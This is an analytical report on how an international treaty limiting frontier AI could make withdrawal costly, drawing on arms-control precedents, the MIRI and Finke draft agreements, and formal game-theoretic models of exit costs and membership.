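# Designing an AI Agreement to Raise the Cost of Withdrawal

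## Leaving a treaty and the ways to make it costly

A treaty is a binding agreement between states, and most treaties contain a clause that lets a member leave. In this report, an AI treaty is one that limits or supervises the development of advanced AI. It would mainly cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which companies train on very large numbers of specialised chips. The leading AI states are those that can develop such models with their own companies, chips and data centres, at present mainly the United States and China.

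No known treaty in force limits frontier AI. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to take effect, but two years later only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). At the United Nations, thirteen years of talks have produced norms and principles, and negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons recently suffered a setback, a UN Foundation fellow tells Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks, with the first meeting due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary says Presidents Trump and Xi have since agreed that humans must always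 take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement of that agreement. Exit terms for an AI treaty therefore exist only in proposals, and practical experience with such terms comes from other fields.

### Withdrawal, breach and suspension

Withdrawal, also called denunciation, is a state's lawful, unilateral act of ending its own membership in a treaty. Helfer (2012) points out in *Terminating Treaties* that a two-party treaty ends when either party withdraws, while a treaty with many members normally continues among the rest. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that restricted missile defences, ended when the United States withdrew in 2002.

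Breach means breaking the rules while still a member. Boris Yeltsin, as Russian president, admitted that his country had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that no state has ever left. A state that suspends a treaty stops performing it for a time, but the treaty still stands, and the parties must not obstruct its resumption. Russia announced that it was suspending New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and accused Washington of non-compliance. Both cases appear in Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which surveys the exit terms of earlier arms and environmental treaties with an AI treaty in mind.

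What the other members may do depends on whether a state breaches the treaty or lawfully withdraws from it. A serious breach gives them legal remedies. If the breach "radically changes the position of every party", as the breach of a limit on frontier AI plausibly would, any other member may suspend the treaty for itself. A lawful withdrawal gives them no such remedies, because the leaving state has done nothing wrong. They can apply any measures the treaty provides for withdrawal, take unfriendly steps already open to them, or leave too. Any serious exit cost, meaning everything a state loses or must bear because it withdraws, therefore has to come from somewhere other than the law of breach.

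Governments sometimes disagree about whether a state has left a treaty or violated it. In 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons. It took this back before the notice period ended, then announced its exit again in 2003. Many members do not recognise that exit, and the United States treats North Korea as a violator. Helfer writes that, as a general rule, a state that tries to leave without meeting the treaty's conditions is still a party and may be in breach if it stops carrying out its obligations.

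### The default rules and the "supreme interests" formula

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 (FCDO, 1980) supplies rules where negotiators leave gaps. Under Article 54, a state may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and a state leaving on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice. Article 62 allows exit after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, it removes an essential basis of their consent, and it radically transforms the duties they have yet to perform. Under Article 70, a state no longer has to perform the treaty once its exit takes effect, but rights and obligations that arose earlier survive. Article 70 applies "unless the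 treaty otherwise provides", so drafters can set different consequences for leaving.

Leaving out an exit clause would be a poor way to lock members into an AI treaty. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who prepared drafts of these rules for the UN's International Law Commission, put disarmament treaties on his list of those that should run indefinitely if they had no exit clause. The list divided the drafters, and their compromise, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, leaves room to argue over whether the parties intended to allow withdrawal or whether the treaty's "nature" implies a right to it. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, so the rules bind it only as far as they have become customary law, which Helfer calls an open question.

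Article 62 gives a state that wants to leave little more certainty. Finke suggests that a state might invoke it if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members in AI. But the article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and that would be hard to argue here because the possibility has already been discussed in print.

Arms control negotiators have usually written their own withdrawal clauses. The ABM Treaty let a party withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject "have jeopardized its supreme interests", and the Non-Proliferation Treaty and New START contain similar clauses. The withdrawing state must give notice and name the events, but it judges for itself whether they are grave enough. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, President George W. Bush explained that the treaty hindered defence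 against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. Under this formula, a state need only explain its decision and wait out the notice period to leave.

Helfer calls the notice rules a deterrent because a state stays bound until its notice expires, so it cannot quit and lawfully do what the treaty forbids the next day. It also remains responsible for breaches committed before it leaves. A state can revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, as North Korea did in 1993. Consequences that begin during the notice period can therefore still persuade a government to stay, while later ones can only punish it for leaving or deter it if it expects them.

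### Why leaving an AI treaty would be dangerous

A state that leaves an AI treaty keeps nearly all its capacity to develop AI. The most detailed proposal so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would ban large training runs and monitor large concentrations of chips. But it would let members keep using existing AI systems, so the chips and data centres would stay where they are, and the technical staff would stay too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and cite a common belief that only some hundreds of researchers are critical to frontier work. A lawful exit under Article 70 would free all of them to resume the banned work.

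How soon a withdrawal matters depends on breakout time, which is how long a state that leaves would need to build what the treaty forbade. Suppose the treaty bans any training run that needs a gigawatt-scale data centre for six months. One member has such a data centre, which it lawfully uses to run existing models. If it switches the chips to training on the day its obligations end, its breakout time is six months. Another member owns the chips but has no building to put them in. Finke cites 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a data centre of this size, and about four months for the quickest frontier facility completed to date. Adding the six-month training run, that member needs between 10 and 18 months. A third member has neither the building nor suitable chips, and must first buy or manufacture the chips.

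The leading AI states are roughly six months apart. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A state with a short breakout time could therefore leave the agreement and gain a useful lead before the others decided how to respond.

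Breakout time can also shrink while the treaty is in force. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. If the treaty forbids training but not building, a state can put up its data centre during the notice period, so the wait that was supposed to protect the others overlaps with the breakout. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by members of one research group, proposes halting production of chips that can train frontier models, making chips that can run only approved models, and retiring the old stock. Every member would then be in the position of the third state in the example. The group is arguing for its own plan, and it concedes that its estimate that a pause could last a decade or more depends on how fast training becomes more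 efficient.

One member's withdrawal may lead others to withdraw. Scher and colleagues hold that a halt works only if it covers every country, since even a joint American and Chinese halt without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before another state caught up. In Finke's most plausible case for using an exit clause, an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build, and members want to leave in time to stay ahead. The same reasoning applies if the outsider is a former member, but the remaining members have less time because the former member may already have the buildings. Its departure would also give them an "extraordinary event" to cite as grounds for withdrawing.

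### What could make departure costly

The proposals and precedents offer a few ways to make withdrawal costly. In the table, "nobody" means that the cost takes effect without a new decision by any other government.

| Device | What it costs the leaver | Who must act for the cost to fall | When it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long notice period | More time under the treaty's limits and inspections | Nobody, while the leaver honours the notice | From the announcement until exit takes effect |
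| Survival clause (some obligations outlast membership) | Continuing duties, such as inspection of equipment gained as a member | Nobody for the duty to bind; other states if the leaver ignores it | After exit, for the term the treaty sets |
| Referral to the UN Security Council | Scrutiny, possibly sanctions | The Council, where any permanent member can veto sanctions | After the announcement, with no fixed date |
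| Snapback (earlier sanctions return without a new vote to impose them) | Sanctions it had previously escaped | A state that triggers the process; under a "reverse veto", a permanent member can block continued relief but not the sanctions' return | At the end of a set countdown |
| Loss of shared compute and joint research | Access to common data centres, models and projects | Whoever runs them, by closing the door | At notice or at exit, as the treaty provides |
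| Guillotine clause (a whole package of agreements ends if one ends) | The other agreements in the package | Nobody | When the package lapses |
| Looser issue linkage (other deals depend on this one politically) | Trade, technology or security deals now at risk | Each partner government | Whenever partners choose |
| Multilateral licensing (chips run only while several states go on approving them) | Use of its own chips | Nobody; the other states simply stop approving | When the current licence runs out |
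| Collective response | Tariffs, export controls or sanctions | Several governments acting together | After they agree |

If other states must decide whether to penalize a withdrawal, the leaving state can bargain with them. It can offer one partner a trade deal, threaten another, and count on the rest to wait for someone else to act first. If the decision belongs to the Security Council, the United States and China can each veto it. Theirs are the departures that would matter most, and referring either one to the Council may lead only to a debate. Snapback restores earlier sanctions, and a new AI treaty would have none to restore against either state. Finke assumes that in such a world the great powers would be "bound by only minor material factors", and that reputation would be their main reason to comply.

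Automatic costs avoid the bargaining, but some still depend on other governments acting. A survival clause binds a state on paper from the moment it leaves, but a state that ignores it suffers nothing until other governments decide to respond. Under multilateral licensing, the chips stop working if the other states do nothing. Finke treats an arrangement of this kind, in which members hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, as the favourable scenario, and plans for a world without it. Automatic costs also fall on a state that had good reason to leave, and they are hard to suspend as a reward for coming back.

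### The price of a locked door

Every device in the table may keep states out as well as hold members in, because governments consider the exit terms before they sign. Finke expects signatories to want a plausible way out, particularly in AI, where a state's view of the risks and benefits may change faster than in other fields. He adds that they become more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little room. Heavy exit costs could therefore reduce the treaty's membership or lead members to violate it secretly when they might otherwise have left openly. A treaty without the United States or China would matter little.

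In judging the clause, a government considers both its own possible departure and how likely the other side is to leave. If the other side's departure worries it more, costly exit is a reason to join. The balance depends partly on how dangerous the government thinks AI is. Finke assumes that states with a stronger belief in large-scale risk will care less about preserving their sovereignty, and points to the nuclear inspections that governments accepted once they feared nuclear war. His own recommendation is a close judgment. He would include a right of withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances largely because some state outside the treaty might have a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Without such a state, he would leave the right out.

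Some ways of making withdrawal costly deter new members more than others. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting reluctant states with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A state would lose these benefits by leaving, so they can raise the cost of exit while making membership more attractive. The threat of sanctions against a state does not attract it to join, though it may reassure it about the other members.

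## What drafts of an AI treaty say about leaving

Scher and colleagues drafted an exit clause that would take away a state's means of breaking out before the state could leave. An ordinary exit clause releases a state from its duties and lets it keep whatever it owns. The group works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Their draft aims to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires monitoring of runs above 10²².

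Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would track chips and check how members use them.

### A year to give up the chips

Article XV of the draft gives the agreement unlimited duration but lets any member withdraw under the "supreme interests" formula used in the ABM Treaty. The withdrawing state must give the CTB 12 months' notice. Unlike the ABM Treaty, the draft does not require the state to name the extraordinary events behind its decision.

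During those 12 months, the withdrawing state has unusual duties. It must help the CTB and the Council's members certify that, after leaving, it "will be unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems". In particular, it must either move all its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips out of its territory and into Council-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable.

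A covered cluster is any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likens this to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so the duty extends well beyond the data centres that train frontier models. It also covers armed forces and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues accept that these may run data centres above the limit for purposes unrelated to AI, and they allow lighter monitoring of such sites during membership, but Article XV makes no exception for them on exit.

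Deciding who takes a withdrawing state's chips is awkward for the two leading AI states. In If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV*, an earlier web version of the clause, a central agency approves where the chips go. The November 2025 draft gives that role to the Executive Council. If the United States were leaving, China would have a say over where American chips went, and the United States would have the same say if China were leaving. If the consensus rule still held during the notice year, either state could also block every proposed location, and then only destroying the chips would satisfy Article XV.

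A state that did all this would pose much less danger than one that left with its data centres intact. Scher and colleagues suggest that if existing chips and the chip supply chain were gone, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for ASI. The certificate would lose value over time, however, because Article XV deals with equipment and places no duty on the state's researchers, who would be free of the treaty's research bans after exit. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run for the same capability would need 1/243 of the operations it needs today, and clusters too small for the treaty to cover would start to pose a risk. Progress would probably be slower if only one country's researchers were free to work on it.

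### What members could do to a former member

Article XII still applies to a state that has left, because it lets a member act against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement. The member needs credible evidence that the target is working towards ASI, or is about to, in ways the draft forbids.

It should normally begin with milder measures, which the draft lists as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, or in an emergency, it may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware and facilities. The draft bases these actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argues that the scale and speed of the threat may require a state to act pre-emptively.

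Article XII also limits the use of force. An action must be necessary and proportionate, must spare civilians where practical, and must not serve as a pretext for annexation or regime change. The acting state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, when the other side verifiably surrenders or destroys the equipment, or when the acting state itself concludes that the threat is over.

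The Executive Council then reviews each action. If it finds that a member acted without need or went too far, it can impose extra monitoring on that member, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against it. But this review comes after the strike. If the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves, and they are among the states most able to carry out a strike.

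The members also promise one another not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation. That promise would not bind a state that had left, and a former member with nuclear weapons could respond to a strike as it would to any other attack. Article XII is therefore a more credible threat against a weak former member than against the United States or China.

The draft is less clear about a state that leaves, keeps its chips and only runs existing chatbots. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that withdrawing states "forgo the right to AI infrastructure". But Article XII requires evidence of activity aimed at ASI, and running existing chatbots does not clearly qualify. The other members would have a better case under Article XV, because the state was still a member when it broke its duty to remove the chips, and it remains responsible for that breach.

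### Why the authors went so far

Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement "needs barriers to withdrawal" because ASI research is dangerous and because, if one state left to race, others might follow. They also intend the year of dismantling to make war less likely, since members that have watched a state's chips leave its territory have less reason to attack it.

They acknowledge that these duties "go beyond what we readily find in the historical record of withdrawal provisions". They note that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty a year's. Their precedent for acting against a former member is Security Council Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test even though it had announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This precedent is narrower than they need, because the Council was using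 its own powers, whereas Article XII would let a single member decide to act. They also concede that the sanctions did not stop North Korea's programme.

Even so, they describe their terms as minimal. They mention stronger options, such as kill switches, chips that need several states' approval to keep running, and data centres in third countries, but leave them out of the draft. In an online reply to a reader, one of them expressed limited confidence in the withdrawal terms and wrote that the team had no particular expertise in this area and that negotiators would bargain hard over such terms. The clause is best read as a first attempt at what a strict exit would require.

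### Drafts with an easier exit

In the MIRI draft, the notice period gives the remaining members time to disarm the state that is leaving. Finke wants one short enough for a member to leave and stay ahead of an outside state that is catching up. He recommends four months, based on how fast countries can build large data centres, and would let the departing state keep its chips. The MIRI draft would not help a member in that position, because a state that gave up its chips could not stay ahead. Scher and colleagues would deal with the outside state through export controls and, if those failed, through Article XII.

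Finke's agreement would also expire after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits on AI. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

The expiry date may matter more than the withdrawal clause to a state that wants to leave. In the fifth year, it can refuse an extension instead of invoking its supreme interests. Finke sees a related weakness in fixed terms, since AI developers who expect no renewal can use the time before expiry to prepare. Interested companies also know when to press governments. A five-year term makes joining easier, but it also lets every member leave on a known date without having to withdraw.

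Without such an outside rival, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause, so a member that wanted to leave would have to wait for the five years to end. He bases this on the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, and on the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The naval treaty is weak support, because Finke himself says that any member could end it on two years' notice after about 14 years, and that several members violated it, in spirit or outright, before Japan gave notice.

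An older draft follows the arms control model more closely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on AI systems above 10²⁴ operations. A state could leave under the same supreme-interests test, but it would have to describe the extraordinary events in its notice to the UN Secretary-General. Its exit would take effect six months after that notice arrived. Members would declare their large concentrations of advanced chips, but a state that left would keep all its chips.

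The Council of Europe's (2024) convention on AI and human rights is the only one of these texts that governments have adopted. Under Article 35, a party may leave at any time without giving a reason, and its exit takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on AI systems that are not yet available for use. Leaving would therefore give a state almost no extra freedom to develop frontier AI, so these easy exit terms are poor evidence of what governments would accept in a treaty that limited frontier development.

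### A notice given on 1 January

Suppose a state with large data centres gives notice of withdrawal under each text, the notice arrives on 1 January, and the Council of Europe convention is in force.

| Text | Exit takes effect | Duties until then | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1 January of the next year | Obey all limits; remove or disable every covered cluster and all advanced chip-making equipment; help to certify the result | No large AI clusters; exposed to Protective Actions if it works towards ASI |
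| Miotti | 1 July | Describe the extraordinary events; obey the compute cap | Keeps its chips and may train |
| Finke | 1 May | Point to extraordinary events; obey the training limit | Keeps its chips and may train |
| Council of Europe | 1 May | Go on protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law in its use of AI | Free of the convention, which did not limit training |

Under the Council of Europe convention, a withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends. If the notice arrives on 1 January, the three months end on 1 April and the state leaves on 1 May. If it had arrived one day earlier, the state would have left on 1 April.

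Under Finke's terms, a state that started building a new data centre on the day it gave notice, and built it as quickly as the fastest construction he cites, would finish at about the time its obligations ended.

The MIRI draft would prevent this if the state complied, but Article XV sets no dates for removing the chips within the year, so the state could lawfully leave most of the work until the autumn. If another member asked on 1 March why nothing had moved, the state would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, but it could truthfully reply that it had until December. The Executive Council could call a challenge inspection, and the state would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, but they would find chips that the state was still entitled to have. The other members might not learn until the last weeks whether the state meant to comply.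 If it had to remove a quarter of its chips every three months, they would see a refusal by the end of March.

### Would a departing state comply?

The main objection to Article XV is that its heaviest duties apply when a state is least willing to perform them. A government that invokes its supreme interests has decided that it can no longer accept the treaty's limits. If it wants to build more powerful AI, it will not first give up the machines it needs to do so.

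A state that obeyed and gave up its chips would also gain little by leaving. It would escape inspections and research bans but lose the chips it had used as a member to run existing AI models. A state that wanted powerful AI would do better to cheat in secret, or to announce its withdrawal and keep its data centres. The states most likely to obey are those that never meant to race for powerful AI, such as one that left because it resented the inspections, and they would lose the most by leaving.

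The duty to dismantle would be useful even if a racing state ignored it. A supreme-interests notice alone does not show what the state plans to do next, but a refusal to dismantle would be strong evidence that it plans to race. The state would still be a member and in breach, so the other members could begin sanctions before it was legally free of the treaty. They would have to catch the refusal early, which is why the missing schedule for dismantling matters.

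The reader who had asked online about the withdrawal terms also doubted that any superpower would sign away power permanently. In the same reply that admitted to low confidence in the terms, the author answered that the draft assumes at least some leaders already fear ASI. Members would keep AI chips from outsiders, so a government could join and have chips to run existing models, or stay out and either have no chips or risk members disrupting its AI work. On this view, Article XV puts a state that leaves in the same position as one that never joined. Similarly, Article VII lets members use their chips only while inspectors can verify that use.

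This is a good answer for countries that import their chips. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds. If the American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments kept to the agreement, most states would have nowhere else to buy AI chips.

The answer is weaker for the United States and China. An American government that left would still depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands for new chips, but it would already have a large stock at home. China has its own chip designers and manufacturers. If either country refused to give up its clusters, the others would have to accept the refusal or use force against a nuclear power. The author conceded that the incentives to stay would come more from leaders' awareness of the risk than from the agreement. A new government in Washington or Beijing that was not worried about the risk would be more likely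 to withdraw and less likely to hand over its chips.

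## Formal models of exit costs and membership

High exit costs can keep states out of a treaty or push members into breaking it. If exit is easy, governments will leave whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient, and partners who fear this will invest less in complying. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes this dilemma but does not calculate how high exit costs should be.

Economists and political scientists have studied exit costs and membership with formal models, which are simplified games between states that they can solve mathematically. The works below deal with the environment, trade, arms control or business contracts, and none covers AI. Their results depend heavily on their assumptions, so it matters which assumptions would hold for an AI treaty.

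### Holding members without an enforcer

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, models treaties between states that no outside authority can enforce. Countries may refuse to join and members may leave, so the terms themselves must make membership worth keeping. In his first model, the number of members, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on one another. In the second, countries face the same choice repeatedly, and a threat to punish a cheater counts only if the others would still want to carry it out once someone had cheated. Both models suggest that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

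Suppose each of ten countries can cut pollution at a cost of 5 to itself, and each country's cut gives all ten, including itself, a benefit of 2 each. If all ten cut, each receives 20 in benefits, or 15 after subtracting its cost. A country that quits still receives 18 from the other nine countries' cuts, so it gains 3 by leaving. The nine could threaten to stop cutting too, but the quitter would not believe them because each would give up 13 by stopping. With only three members, the threat is believable. Each member gains 1 when all three cut, but if one left, the other two would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would stop.

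Small groups therefore hold together more easily, but how small depends on the problem. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) finds that three countries are too many to sustain cooperation on some problems, while even 200 can sustain it on others. It also finds that the more there is to gain from cooperation, the fewer countries can sustain it.

In the invented case, an exit cost above 3 would keep all ten countries in the agreement once they had joined. It would not persuade the tenth to join, because that country would still get 15 inside and 18 outside. To bring it in, the others would have to reward members or penalize outsiders. The MIRI draft does both, since members may use AI chips under inspection while outsiders cannot buy them.

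Free-riding is probably a smaller problem for an AI treaty between the United States and China, because each would know that its own departure could end the agreement, as in the group of three. The danger is that one of them may want the agreement to end because it expects to win the race that follows. Losing the other side's restraint would not deter that state, so the exit cost would have to exceed what it hopes to gain from racing.

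### Deeper limits and heavier penalties

That gain grows with the strictness of the treaty. In the 1990s, scholars including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally obey treaties without much enforcement. They saw most violations as problems to manage through consultation, technical help and greater openness. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is generally high but dispute that this shows enforcement matters little. They argue that states choose which treaties to sign and mostly choose ones that ask for little, so compliance can be high even without much enforcement.

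One measure of a treaty's "depth" is how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. In one example, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement, and both discount the future at 5 percent per period. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs only the mild threat that a violation will bring back high tariffs for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the profit from cheating rises faster than the benefit of cooperating. Even if the punishment lasts forever, the two countries can sustain a cut of at most 37.19 percent.

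That ceiling exists because the only punishment in the example is losing the agreement itself. To go deeper, the two states would need a further loss that does not depend on the tariffs, which an exit cost could supply. A ban on training frontier models would be very deep by this measure, since the leading companies would otherwise keep training them. The good record of shallower treaties is therefore weak evidence that an AI treaty could do without exit costs.

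The example concerns cheating, however, and a cheater can profit until its partner notices. A state that withdraws openly gives warning, which reduces its head start. The penalty needed to prevent open withdrawal may therefore be smaller than the one needed to prevent cheating, if the notice period gives the others enough time to respond.

### Putting something valuable at risk

A penalty also has to be believable. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) studied how businesses use "hostages" in their dealings, valuable things that a party puts at risk to back its promise. He distinguishes credible commitments, which partners make to each other to protect a relationship, from credible threats, which a rival makes alone to gain an advantage. Both appear mainly alongside specialized investments that are hard to reverse.

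Two states could raise the cost of withdrawal by building a joint data centre in a third country. Each would pay for half and lose access if it left. Because the money would already be spent, this penalty would not depend on the other state's willingness to punish. A promise to impose sanctions after a withdrawal is less certain, because the remaining state would have to decide to impose them when doing so may be expensive.

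An asset held as a hostage deters withdrawal only if the departing state values it. But if the other side values it too, that side may be tempted to invent a violation and keep it. A data centre is valuable to both sides, so both would need to trust whoever guards it.

### Pricing a temporary escape

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, consider a government that wants to keep a treaty but comes under sudden pressure to break it. Many trade agreements have escape clauses, which let a member temporarily suspend a promise without leaving, and Rosendorff and Milner ask how much using one should cost.

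Their model has two identical countries. Each does best if it raises trade barriers while the other keeps its own low, and worst if the reverse happens. Both prefer mutual restraint to mutual protection. In every period, a government learns how hard its domestic firms are pressing for protection, but not how hard they will press later or how hard the other country's firms are pressing now. The agreement sets a penalty, *k*, for using the escape clause. If the penalty reached a ceiling, *K*, a government would be indifferent between paying it and abandoning the agreement for good.

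If the temporary gain from protection is smaller than *k*, the government keeps its promise. If the gain is larger and *k* is below the ceiling *K*, the government accepts the penalty, protects its firms and returns to the agreement in the next period. When *k* is above *K*, nobody uses the clause, and the first very strong shock makes the government quit permanently. A low penalty makes the agreement durable but lets members escape it constantly, while a penalty above *K* secures strict compliance only until the agreement collapses. The countries do best with a penalty between these extremes, and they would choose it themselves. Governments that care less about the future have a lower ceiling and need a lower penalty.

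A government pays the penalty voluntarily because its partners would otherwise treat it as a cheat and stop cooperating, so no outside body has to collect it. The institution only has to verify the payment and tell the other members.

Rosendorff and Milner support their argument with the record of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose members used its costly escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994 but brought over two thousand cases under its less costly antidumping rules after 1970. In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, Bagwell and Staiger (2004) examine agreements in which each government alone knows how much political pressure it is under. A "supreme interests" clause would raise the same difficulty, because the other members cannot check a government's reasons for leaving. Making withdrawal costly discourages a government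 from inventing such reasons.

An AI treaty differs from this model because an escape may be harder to reverse. A country that raises a tariff for a year can lower it again, but a country that suspends a training ban for a year may keep the AI model it trained. Its partners then have much less reason to tolerate the escape, and the country has less reason to return. The formal model therefore gives little support for a temporary escape from a ban on frontier training. It may suit smaller obligations better, such as a reporting deadline that a member could pay to miss.

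Rosendorff and Milner also note that arms control treaties, including the ABM Treaty, have usually lacked such temporary escapes, though some allow withdrawal. They suggest that arms control exposes leaders to fewer surprises at home, since the public and interest groups are less involved and the military often helps negotiate the terms. AI is closer to trade, because large companies have money at stake in the limits and would press governments to relax them. An AI treaty would thus face the political shocks of a trade agreement, with less room for the temporary escapes that trade agreements use.

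### Why lasting terms are harder to agree

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, adds a difficulty that arises before signing. States must choose among several possible agreements before they can enforce one, and those that expect to live with the terms for a long time have more reason to hold out for better ones.

He models the first stage as a war of attrition between two states that want different versions of a deal. Both lose by waiting, and the first to give in accepts the other's version. If they do not settle at once, the average wait is

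(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x − y is the difference in value between the two versions, c₁ and c₂ are the costs that each state bears while they have no deal, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. A low r means that they care a great deal about later years.

In his numerical example, the difference is 1, each state's cost is 5 and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. The average wait is then one year, and the states have about a 63 percent chance of settling within a year. If the rate falls to 5 percent, the average wait rises to two years and the chance of settling within one year falls to about 39 percent. These figures are for the slowest outcome the model allows, and the states may settle sooner.

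Costly exit could make states bargain harder because it makes the terms last longer. If the United States and China could leave an AI treaty easily, neither would lose much by accepting a training limit that slightly favoured the other. If they expected to be bound for decades, they would argue much harder over the limit. Fearon finds that a shorter expected period of cooperation brings quicker agreement, which supports the five-year term that Finke recommends. Rosendorff and Milner argue that escape clauses also make agreement easier, because they keep the first division of the gains from being final.

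The formula also implies that higher costs of having no deal shorten the wait for one. Two governments that both feared an AI catastrophe would therefore settle sooner, even on lasting terms, but governments that thought they were winning the race would not. Fearon interprets the early Cold War this way. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output forever, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Fearon acknowledges that difficulties with inspection also held back agreement in those years, so the case does not isolate the effect of bargaining.

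His model leaves open whether states would still delay if they could choose among more than two deals. Standard bargaining models predict that states would agree immediately if they could make any offer and knew each other's costs. Delay can still occur when each side is unsure how much the other needs a deal, which is likely in negotiations over AI.

### An illustration with two equal states

In this example with invented numbers, two states join an AI treaty. Each then learns how much it would gain by leaving, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10. A state that leaves loses membership benefits worth 2 and bears a further exit cost K, which the drafters choose and nobody receives. A state leaves if its gain is more than 2 + K.

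When K is 0, a state leaves if its gain exceeds 2, which happens 80 percent of the time. The chance falls to 40 percent when K is 4 and to zero when K is 8. Before a state knows its gain, the option to leave is worth (8 − K)²/20 to it on average. But each state also loses L if the other leaves. The table shows the result when L is 5.

| Exit cost K | Chance that each state leaves | Value of its own option to leave | Expected harm from the other's departure | Net effect |
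|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 3.2 | 4.0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.8 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| 8 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both states do best with the high exit cost (K = 8) and worst with the middle one (K = 4). Raising K from 0 to 4 halves the expected harm, from 4 to 2, but lowers the value of the option to leave by 2.4, partly because a state that still leaves now incurs the exit cost. Raising K from 4 to 8 reduces the expected harm by another 2 and lowers the option's value by only 0.8.

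A state prefers K = 8 to K = 0 if L is greater than 4, but it prefers K = 4 to K = 0 only if L is greater than 6. K = 4 is the worst of the three choices whenever L is between 2 and 6, and it is never the best. Drafters who choose a moderate penalty as a safe compromise could therefore make both states worse off.

The exit cost also affects whether the states sign. Suppose that without a treaty each state would take its gain, worth 5 on average, and suffer the harm L. A treaty with free exit is always better than no treaty, because a member can still leave and the other state may choose to stay. A treaty with K = 8 is better than no treaty only if L is greater than 3, and one with K = 4 only if L is greater than about 3.7. If L is between these values, the states would sign the treaty with the higher exit cost but not the one with the lower.

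If the departing state paid K to the state it left behind, the best exit cost would instead equal the harm. When L and K are both 5, each state leaves 30 percent of the time, and the payment covers the harm from the other's departure. Each state's option to leave is then worth 0.45, compared with 0 under a full lock. Rosendorff and Milner mention a similar idea in contract law, where a party may break a contract if it pays for the damage. It is hard to see what payment could make up for losing a race to build dangerous AI, so this solution may work only for less serious departures.

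### When the states are unequal

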